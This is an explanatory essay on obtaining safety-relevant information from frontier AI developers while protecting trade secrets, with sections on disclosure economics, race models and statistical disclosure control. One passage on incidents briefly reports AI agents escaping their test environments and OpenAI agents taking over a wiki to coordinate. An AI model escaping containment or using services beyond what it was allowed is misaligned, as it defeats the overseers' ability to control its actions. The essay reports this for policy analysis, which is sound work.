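# How to obtain commercially sensitive safety information from AI developers without harmful disclosure

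## What outsiders need to know and why developers withhold it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the facts outsiders need to judge how risky those models are. Governments, researchers and the public want these facts, but the companies keep many of them secret, some for business reasons and some because people could use them to cause harm.

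The aims of informing outsiders and protecting commercially sensitive information conflicted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before publication, saying the material could speed up other AI developers.

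### Four kinds of information

Most of what outsiders ask for concerns computing power, incidents, evaluations of what a model can do, or practices inside the company.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest information to quantify. Regulators like it because they can get it before the model exists and decide early which models to examine more closely. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used compute this way. It required reporting from 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). But compute also gives competitors insight into a model's likely performance and its developer's costs, according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*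 (Belfield, 2025).

A company may also reveal how much compute it used for a training run without publishing the figure. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed actually achieved, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer announces a run of 100 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. A rival that guesses the chips achieve 40% of that speed would estimate the total at about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Attackers would care more about where the chips are. Belfield takes the risk of revealing locations seriously but expects them to become obvious anyway, since satellite data can show features such as gas turbines beside a data centre.

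An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Legislators need to know about incidents to decide whether new rules are needed, and other developers need to know so they can check their own systems for the same fault. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major cases by September 2026 in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments. In one of them, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. Later in September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

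A rival could learn about an unannounced model from an incident's logs, and an attacker could use a full account of the incident as instructions. Kolt and colleagues propose that incident reports describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. This approach protects a company from its rivals much better than it protects anyone from attackers, because attackers want to know about the hazardous use.

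Capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. They matter even for unreleased models. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should give assurances about these models, since they could be stolen or cause trouble inside the company. A government that learns of a new biological capability can ask for further tests or stronger safeguards. But the same result would show rivals that the capability is achievable and show attackers which model is worth stealing. The methods can be as sensitive as the scores, because a full account of a biological evaluation includes the extra training and software that testers used to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities.

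Internal practices are the hardest to define. They include how a company trains its models to behave, how it monitors them when its own staff use them, and how it guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outside scientists and other developers want this information so they can develop common safety standards. Cotra (2026), a METR investigator writing in a personal capacity, argues in the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies need enough detail to try each other's safety methods on their own systems, and that published documents rarely provide it. But a description detailed enough for others to copy a method may also reveal other parts of how the company trains its models. A list of access controls and the schedule for fixing software flaws would help an intruder.

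### What disclosure can damage

Developers call all of this "sensitive", a word that covers several kinds of disclosure harm, which is the damage caused when information reaches someone who should not have it.

Losing a competitive advantage harms only the company, which paid for a discovery that a rival then gets for free. The same leak can also speed up other developers, which is a separate worry. If AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe, a faster race harms everyone, and a company could believe this without any thought for its profits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both commercially sensitive material, such as compute and training information, and material useful to malicious actors. For the METR redactions, Anthropic cited the acceleration of other developers. An outsider who sees a redacted passage cannot tell which motive led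 to it, and a company always looks better giving the public-spirited one.

Even strong advocates of openness accept some secrecy about information that would help attackers. Legal liability is a less clear-cut reason for secrecy. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data would reveal scraped copyrighted material and so provide evidence for lawsuits, which would harm the company but might benefit the people whose work it took. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report safety test results may discourage some developers from testing thoroughly.

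Developers also withhold information because the public may misread it. A company that reports its incidents honestly can look worse than one that reports nothing. Evidence can be ambiguous even to experts; much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. But secrecy also causes misreading. Belfield gives the example of a government that first hears of a powerful model from a company blog post and clamps down too hard.

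No single remedy addresses every reason developers withhold information. Filing a figure confidentially with a government keeps it from rivals but doesn't help a company that fears prosecution by that government. For that problem, Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from liability arising from what they report.

### How far a trade secret reaches

In law, much of this argument is about trade secrets. According to Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, information generally qualifies as a trade secret if the company guards it, the public does not already know it, and it is commercially valuable because it is secret. The details vary between federal, state and common law.

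Model weights and clever algorithms easily qualify as trade secrets. Training data, compute, research ideas and business plans can also qualify. So can knowledge of what does not work, since a rival who hears of a failed experiment need not repeat it. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing some capability can be a trade secret. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secret protection for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity figures.

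All four kinds of information, including safety tests, can therefore fall under the definition. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient testing procedure that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could then lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good. Companies also have good reason to treat every borderline case as a trade secret until a court decides otherwise, and often only a court can settle the question.

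The trade secret test considers information's value to competitors but not its value to the public. Establishing that information is a trade secret therefore doesn't settle whether the company ought to disclose it. How far a US law may compel disclosure is partly a constitutional question, because courts treat trade secrets as property.

### Protecting the inputs and protecting the result

Sometimes outsiders need only a result calculated from secret information, not the information itself. Suppose five developers agree to publish their combined training compute for the year. Whoever adds up the five figures may see them, and preventing this is called input protection. Readers may also be able to work out individual figures from the published total. For example, a developer that knows three of the other figures are tiny can subtract its own from the total to estimate its main rival's. Preventing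 this is called output protection. A company needs both protections because its figure could leak through either the person doing the adding or the published total.

Several techniques protect inputs:

- A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot see, and attestation is a signed statement from the hardware showing which program is running there.
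- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their figures.
- A zero-knowledge proof convinces an outsider that a statement is true, for instance that a training run stayed below some limit, and reveals nothing else.
- A trusted intermediary sees the confidential information and passes on only what the parties have agreed; a law can also hold it to statistical purposes, so that it may describe the group but never act against a company that supplied data.
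- An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access resembling an employee's, and so sees the inputs under the company's own roof.

Others work on what comes out:

- An aggregate combines several companies' figures into a total, average or count.
- A generic description replaces a secret detail with a category, a range or a summary.
- Redaction removes the detail altogether, and a redaction statement tells readers whether anything is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.
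- Differential privacy adds random noise, so that the published figure barely depends on any one contributor.

### Who should be told what

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted a general principle on disclosure when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the seventh commitment, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the others, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to ...". They should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

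The commitments imply that commercially sensitive information should still be made public if the benefit is large enough to outweigh the sensitivity. Their weakness is that they are voluntary and don't give anyone the job of making that judgment, so each company decides whether to disclose its own secrets.

Belfield proposes a list of what the principle might mean before a training run begins. Companies would share:

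- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute
- a description of the training data
- the expected capabilities and risks
- the plan for monitoring the model during training
- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster
- the security measures
- the names of the evaluators, with the time and resources they will have

A government can check the items against one another, which is part of the appeal. Duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, so the government can question a company whose figures are inconsistent. Unfortunately, a rival with the same figures can make the same calculations. For dates, compute, data and expected capability, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, so the hardest cases remain about as unresolved as they were under the Commitments.

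Kolt and colleagues are more definite, proposing that only governments receive details of development and deployment. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. Reports to these experts and developers could omit the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess it from the tests described. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors.

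| Information | Belfield | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a training run | Public or government, after weighing | Government only |
| Location of the cluster | Public or government, after weighing; government only if publication raises risk | Government only |
| Dangerous capabilities | Public or government, after weighing | Government, contributing developers, experts |
| Security measures | Public assurance that they suffice; details to government | Government, contributing developers, experts |
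| Incidents | Not on the list | Government, contributing developers, experts |

Kolt and colleagues count security measures as safeguards that other developers can learn from, while Belfield worries that information about them would help attackers. Belfield adds that direct exchanges between competitors can raise problems under competition law, which a third party or a government process could reduce. Belfield's caution seems right for the details of security measures, since they could leak from each additional recipient. Kolt and colleagues also admit that their categories overlap, because a technique for making a model behave is both a safeguard and development know-how.

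METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two standards that its staff contributed to. STREAM sets out what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far covers only chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge whether an evaluator is good or just friendly to the developer.

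By December 2025, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Legislators in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois drafted bills to make such policies compulsory, and New York and California have since enacted theirs. The drafts that Hattingh examined in September 2025 required less disclosure than the companies had promised in Seoul, because they let a developer redact anything it considered necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public needed it.

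METR now uses redaction statements in its own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR could tell readers that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, which appears to be more than Kolt and colleagues had in mind for independent experts. Their proposal that developers exchange safety information with each other has made less progress. Cotra reports that people have tried sharing evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult, so competitors still learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish.

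## What economic theory predicts about disclosure

The best-known economic result on disclosure is that, under certain conditions, nearly every company voluntarily reveals what it knows about its own products, because customers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose many developers each know how safe their own model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally common. Customers can't see these scores, so they pay according to how safe they believe each model is, but any developer can prove its score for free. If nobody discloses, customers assume each model is average and value it at 0.5. Developers above 0.5 then do better by disclosing. The remaining models now average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 disclose too. This continues until every developer has disclosed except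 the worst, which gains nothing by disclosing.

AI companies don't disclose information as freely as this theory predicts. If they did, governments would have little need for disclosure laws. Later models change one or another of the theory's assumptions to explain why companies withhold information.

### Adding a cost of disclosure

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is costly. The cost could be the expense of proving a claim, or the damage when competitors or regulators use the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) puts this model and several others into a single framework, and the example above fits it with only a small change.

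If disclosure costs c, in the same units as quality, a developer of quality x that discloses ends up with x − c. If every developer below some threshold t stays silent, customers value the silent models at their average quality, t/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well whether it discloses or not, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

When c is 0.05, the bottom 10% of developers stay silent. That share rises to 40% when c is 0.2, and nobody discloses when c is 0.5 or more. Silence also becomes harder to interpret. When c is 0.2, customers value every silent developer's model at 0.2. A developer whose model is worth 0.35 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.15, while one whose model is worth 0.05 benefits from being overvalued.

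Confidential channels, such as a private filing with a regulator, can lower c, the cost of disclosing. A channel that cut c from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the share of developers that stay silent from 40% to 10%, but the remaining 10% are the ones a regulator most needs to hear from. The channel must also preserve the reward for disclosing, because customers give a developer no credit for a result that only a regulator sees. Either the regulator has to offer something in return, or a trusted intermediary has to publish a conclusion that customers believe.

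The cost of disclosure may also rise with quality, because rivals gain more from copying better methods. Suppose it is a fixed fraction of quality. If the fraction is below one half, everyone discloses, just as if disclosure were free. Above one half, universal silence becomes stable, since even the best developer would keep less by disclosing than the 0.5 it gets by saying nothing. Full disclosure remains possible if customers assume the worst about anyone silent, but Bertomeu and colleagues argue that silence is the more plausible outcome. A 2025 forum essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests that AI companies may have this sort of motive. A company might keep a good safety technique to itself to be "the only safe lab", or because the technique would also make a rival's model more useful. A regulator would be wrong to infer from such a company's silence that its safety methods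 were poor.

### Conditions that fail for AI developers

Unraveling requires customers to know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this condition in 1985, and in his model some companies stay silent even when disclosure is free. In the running example, suppose only half of developers have tested their models, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Developers that tested and scored below about 0.41 then stay silent, because customers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran the test. If 90% have tested, the threshold falls to about 0.24. Publishing a list of the tests a developer has run, without the results, would therefore put pressure on it to publish the results too. The list would usually reveal much less than the results, though it could still give away a trade secret.

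The audience also has to be sceptical enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it. Those players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of customers who always assume a product is safe raises profits for both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose. Feedback about AI risk is slow and rare, so the public will probably often be too trusting when developers withhold information.

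Another assumption is that a company reveals everything or nothing. AI companies can instead publish the benchmarks on which they do well and say little about the rest. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem, but its experiment suggests that partial information can still be valuable. Over ten rounds, participants decided whether to delegate predictions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved participants' results enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. However, the experimenters chose which fact to show, whereas a developer would choose for itself. Even participants who saw both facts under-used the good systems, delegating only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

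The theory fits frontier AI worst when the harm falls on people other than the customer. In economic models of disclosure, a company that stays silent loses money because customers suspect its product is bad and pay less for it. A customer who wants help with programming has little reason to pay less for an AI model that might also help a stranger build a weapon. People also disagree about whether some results are good or bad. A high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator but may impress an investor, so the two could draw opposite conclusions when a developer withholds its score.

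### Duties to disclose and the value of not knowing

Requiring companies to disclose their risks when voluntary disclosure fails can backfire if they must pay to learn about those risks, as *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. Its maker earns 100 if customers know it is harmless, 60 if they know it is dangerous and 80 if nobody knows. If the maker must disclose any test result, it earns either 100 or 60 after testing, an average of 80. It earns the same without testing, so it won't pay for a test.

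Without a duty to disclose, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If half of all companies test, those that publish nothing are a mix of companies that haven't tested and companies that found a danger, and each earns about 73. A company that tests earns about 87 on average. Testing is worth paying for because a company can hide a bad result, and because a company with no result to show comes under suspicion. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, companies also adjust their prices, so testing keeps some value under a duty to disclose, but always less than it has without one.

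Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could leave society better off, and they could not find a simple rule for which would be better in a given case. Mandatory disclosure makes companies reveal the bad news they already have. When disclosure is voluntary, companies look for more information but publish only the favourable part.

The problem would disappear if the government could require the right tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell point out that testing requirements have gaps even for simple products. American rules, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Tests for dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen yet would presumably be much harder to specify. Regulators also need a way to find out what a company knows, such as subpoenas or testimony under oath, because otherwise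 a company could run a test and deny having done so.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for all the harm it causes however careful it was, also removes the conflict in the model. Customers expect full compensation, so they stop caring about the risk, while the company still wants to know how much it will owe. This works much less well for frontier AI, because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes people worry about, and many of the victims would not be its customers.

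Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to catalogue what such avoidance might look like at AI companies. A company can influence what research gets done, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. Polinsky and Shavell's model covers the first two. The catalogue's remedies include compulsory experiments, whistleblower protection, outside risk assessments and changes to liability. It also lists weaker confidentiality protections, which force companies to reveal existing evidence, and stronger legal privileges, which make it safer to create evidence but work against disclosure. Because the catalogue is based on other industries, it doesn't show how common these practices are in AI. *On closed-door AI safety research* offers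 only conflicting anecdotes. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, described pushback against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, while Leo Gao, who works there, said that most such research is published.

### Why a certifier may say very little

A developer could instead let a third party inspect its secrets and vouch for it. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies an intermediary that learns a seller's quality and then chooses what to tell buyers. In the model, an intermediary with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

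The running example shows why. Suppose buyers assume that any uncertified model is worth 0. If the certifier publishes exact scores, no developer will pay more than its own score. The most profitable fee is then 0.5, which only the top half of developers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of 0.25 per developer in the market. If the certifier gives everyone the same certificate, buyers value a certified model at 0.5, and every developer will pay almost that much to avoid being the only one without a certificate. The certifier earns nearly twice as much this way, even though buyers learn almost nothing about individual models.

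According to Lizzeri, competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. But monopoly is not the only cause of vague certificates. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. A public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Existing labels follow the same pattern. *Coarse Grades* contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the exact energy use. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, usually keep the exact test results confidential.

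The profit motive in Lizzeri's model may not apply to a nonprofit like METR. But evaluators depend on developers for access and have to negotiate over what they may publish, which could still lead them to disclose little. A bare "pass" also protects trade secrets better than a score does, so outsiders who see one cannot tell whether the evaluator was protecting a real secret or lacked the bargaining power to publish more.

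### What rivals do with the information

In the models discussed so far, the harm from disclosure falls only on the discloser. Researchers use race models to study whether information that reaches competitors makes everyone less safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winning team's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

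For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less to gain from cutting corners. The first row shows why publishing capabilities can be dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. But in the second row, where the rivalry is milder and cutting corners has more effect on who wins, public information is safer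 than private information.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of a race between two states, a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

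The two results differ because of decisiveness, the degree to which small leads rather than luck decide the race. When capabilities are public, rivals that find they are far apart compete less, but rivals that find they are close cut corners to win. If small leads decide the race and enmity is high, the second effect dominates and public information is more dangerous than private. If luck matters enough, cutting corners gains too little to be worth the risk, and public information is safer. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes when decisiveness (m) is about 6.

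Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without revealing how many it had. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and America built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it led America to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases help explain the model, but they aren't a test of it, because the researchers chose them after the fact and could only guess how decisive each race was.

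The race models give a reason to keep capability information from rivals when a race is close, but not from a regulator that doesn't leak. They also leave out Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers. Both models treat capability as fixed, so learning about a rival may make a team more reckless but never more capable. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but supporting it requires a different model. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, technical knowledge can pass between competitors, and a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

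### Costs that nobody has measured

How much disclosure to expect from AI developers depends heavily on c, which none of this theoretical work measures for them. In the simplest example, 90% of developers disclose when c = 0.05, and none do when c = 0.5.

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated such costs in another setting, using 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies forecast their earnings. They measured costs in units of the typical variation in earnings per share, and found an average of about 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 4. With that spread, roughly a third of the costs would be negative, meaning that the company gained by disclosing, whether the news was good or bad. This helps explain why companies often forecast bad results. If every company faced the same fixed cost, none would forecast results below the threshold.

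The method works because companies eventually report their actual earnings whether or not they made a forecast, so researchers can see what the companies that made no forecast had withheld. When an AI developer withholds a capability test result, there is usually no later figure that reveals it. The estimate also assumes that the cost of disclosure, c, is unrelated to the news being disclosed. This seems unlikely for AI, where a more impressive result is often more valuable to keep secret. A regulator that received both published and withheld results could at least compare them, though it would still need to find out what disclosure had cost the companies that chose it. Until someone does this, a developer can attribute any amount of silence to a high enough c, and outsiders cannot disprove it.

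## Why totals from a handful of companies can expose each one

A developer that refuses to publish its own figures might still let someone publish a total that includes them. National statistical agencies, for example, collect sales, wages and production figures that companies regard as secret, usually under laws that protect the data, and publish totals for whole industries. Contributing to a total should harm a developer much less than publishing its own figures, so it could lower the cost of disclosure, c.

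There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, whereas most industries contain hundreds or thousands of companies. When so few contribute to a total, a rival can sometimes work out a single company's figure from it, even if secure multiparty computation has kept the inputs secret.

### When a total is safe to publish

Agencies usually assume that anyone trying to work out a company's figure from a total is a competitor that contributed to the same total and can subtract its own figure. If only two companies contribute, each can find the other's figure exactly. The usual minimum is therefore three contributors, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual by European statisticians. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a 2005 primer for US federal agencies, notes that some of them require five. A higher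 minimum gives some protection against companies that pool what they know.

Counting the contributors to a total doesn't account for their size. If one company makes up 99% of the total, the total is a good estimate of that company's figure, however many others contribute. The dominance rule therefore blocks publication of a total if the n largest contributors make up more than k% of it.

Some agencies apply the dominance rule only to the largest contributor, which Hundepool and colleagues consider inadequate. In their example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest is half the total, well under a 90% limit. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

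The p% rule tests for exactly this calculation. Let T be the total, x1 the largest contribution and x2 the second largest. The total is unsafe if

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The second-largest company can subtract its own figure from the total to get T − x2, which is an upper bound on x1 because no company's contribution can be negative. This bound exceeds x1 by T − x1 − x2, the combined contribution of all the smaller companies. If that excess is less than p% of x1, the bound is too close to x1. No other single contributor can estimate a competitor's figure this closely in percentage terms, so a total that passes this test protects the smaller companies too.

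Suppose five developers, A to E, used 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3 units of compute last year. The table compares their total with two other totals, using p = 10.

| Contributors | Total | B's upper bound for A | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50, B 30, C 12, D 5, E 3 | 100 | 70 | 40% | Safe |
| A 50, B 30, E 3 | 83 | 53 | 6% | Unsafe |
| A 50, B 30, E 3, plus 100 start-ups with 0.01 each | 84 | 54 | 8% | Unsafe |

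The three-company total meets the usual minimum number of contributors but still fails to protect A's figure. Adding a hundred start-ups barely helps, because A's protection depends on how much compute the smaller companies used, not on how many of them there are.

A dominance rule covering the two largest contributors would also block the three-company total, but Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule because the dominance rule blocks some totals unnecessarily. They also insist that agencies keep the value of p secret. If B knew that the five-company total had passed with p = 10, it could infer that C, D and E together used at least a tenth as much as A, and lower its upper bound for A from 70 to about 64. An AI regulator could therefore say that it uses the p% rule without publishing the value of p.

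Agencies can publish an unsafe total if the exposed companies agree. In the three-company example, A's consent would barely be enough. A could still subtract its own 50 from 83 and estimate B's figure as 33, which is 10% too high, the smallest error that p = 10 allows. If A also published its own figure, it would expose B, because E could subtract A's 50 and its own 3 from the total and find that B used exactly 30.

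### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals can together reveal a company's figure even if each is safe alone. Suppose C leaves the survey after its first year. To let readers compare the two years, the agency republishes the first year's total without C, which lowers it from 100 to 88. Both totals pass the p% rule at p = 10, but the difference between them is C's 12 units.

Without the recalculation, subtracting this year's total from last year's would give C's exact figure only if the other four companies' figures hadn't changed. Developers' compute changes quickly, so the result would usually be a rough estimate. It would be easier to work out a single company's figure from a running total of something that changes rarely, such as the number of serious incidents.

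Different publishers can cause the same problem without noticing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage figures from a quarterly census of employers, and each state can publish its own figures. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that someone could feasibly combine one state's release with the Bureau's to undo the protection of another state's data. Two governments that published totals for overlapping groups of AI developers would run a similar risk.

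Tables with several totals need extra protection. If an agency withholds one unsafe figure but publishes the rest of the row and the row's total, anyone can recover the missing figure by subtraction. The agency therefore also withholds some safe figures, a practice statisticians call complementary suppression. The numbers below come from an example by Hundepool and colleagues, with AI labels added.

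| Compute used | Training | Other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developers | withheld | withheld | 7 |
| New developers | withheld | withheld | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

New developers can't have used more than 3 units for training, since they used only 3 in all. Established developers must therefore have used between 3 and 6 units for training. If that range is too narrow, the agency has to withhold one of the totals too.

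It is hard to choose by hand which figures to withhold. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* shows a table of 16 figures with at least two withheld in every affected row and column. Adding two rows and subtracting two columns still reveals one of the withheld figures. A pattern that did protect the table withheld 9 of the 16. Webb and colleagues report that suppression removes about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in the employment and wage tables. With five or six developers, almost any breakdown by country or use would have mostly empty cells, so a regulator would do better to publish a single total.

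### Rounding, ranges, delays and growth rates

An agency can make a figure less precise instead of withholding it. If it rounds the unsafe three-company total from 83 to 80, readers know only that the total lies between 75 and 85. B's upper bound for A rises from 53 to 55, which is just enough to pass at p = 10. Readers lose little, though they could miss a small change from one year to the next.

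Rounding distorts small counts more than large ones. Under random rounding to multiples of 5, a count of 3 has a 60% chance of becoming 5 and a 40% chance of becoming 0. This is right on average, but a reader of a single table could see no incidents where there were three. The rounded figures also may not add up to the published totals unless the agency uses a more complicated method that forces them to.

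Publishing a range, such as "between 75 and 100", hides more than rounding to the nearest 10. It also hides growth until the total crosses a boundary, and then makes a small change look large. Statisticians can calculate the ranges that protect a table with the least loss of precision. According to Hundepool and colleagues, agencies haven't adopted this method, partly because most users seem to prefer actual figures and partly because it tends to affect more of the table.

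The US Census Bureau has also altered each company's figure by a small percentage before adding up the figures. If it randomly raised or lowered each of the five developers' figures by 10%, the total of 100 would typically be wrong by about 6. With 500 companies of equal size, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would be wrong by less than 0.5%.

Delaying publication keeps a figure exact but makes it less useful to rivals. How much less useful depends on how well they can guess what has changed since. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024, and 1.7 million a year later. Suppose a total published a year late let a rival work out the 2024 figure exactly. If the rival guessed that OpenAI's capacity had since grown between threefold and fivefold,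 it would put the 2025 figure between 1.2 and 1.9 million. That range is about as precise as Epoch AI's estimates, which are already public. A regulator relying on the same late total would know no more about the present than the rival.

A publisher can also release only the growth in the total. If it sets the first year's total to 100, an index of 260 in a later year means the total is 2.6 times what it was in the first. This shows the trend but hides the level of compute, which is often what companies most want to protect. Hundepool and colleagues note that ratios and indexes usually don't have the subtraction problem, because the published numbers aren't sums of the companies' figures.

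They make an exception when outsiders can estimate the ratio's denominator. Suppose A's compute grows from 50 to 150, B's from 30 to 60 and E's from 3 to 6, which gives an index of 260 (first year = 100). If B knows roughly what share of compute each company had in the first year, it can remove its own growth from the index. Even if B knows only that E's compute ended somewhere between zero and five times its starting level, it can calculate that A's compute grew to between 2.8 and 3.1 times its starting level, close to the true figure of 3.

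### Differential privacy

The methods so far depend on guessing what a rival knows. Differential privacy instead limits what anyone can learn about one contributor from a published figure, whatever else they know. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to the true figure. It is an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition.

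Let D be the full set of data and D′ the same set with one contributor removed. A publishing method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible published results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. At ε = 1, including a company can make any result at most 2.7 times more or less likely. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company reported many incidents and a 50% chance that it reported none. After seeing the published total, the rival could be at most 73% sure of either.

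The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the answer. If the publisher counts at most 20 incidents per company, the sensitivity is 20. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off symmetrically. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, so when ε is 1 the scale is 20. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 28.

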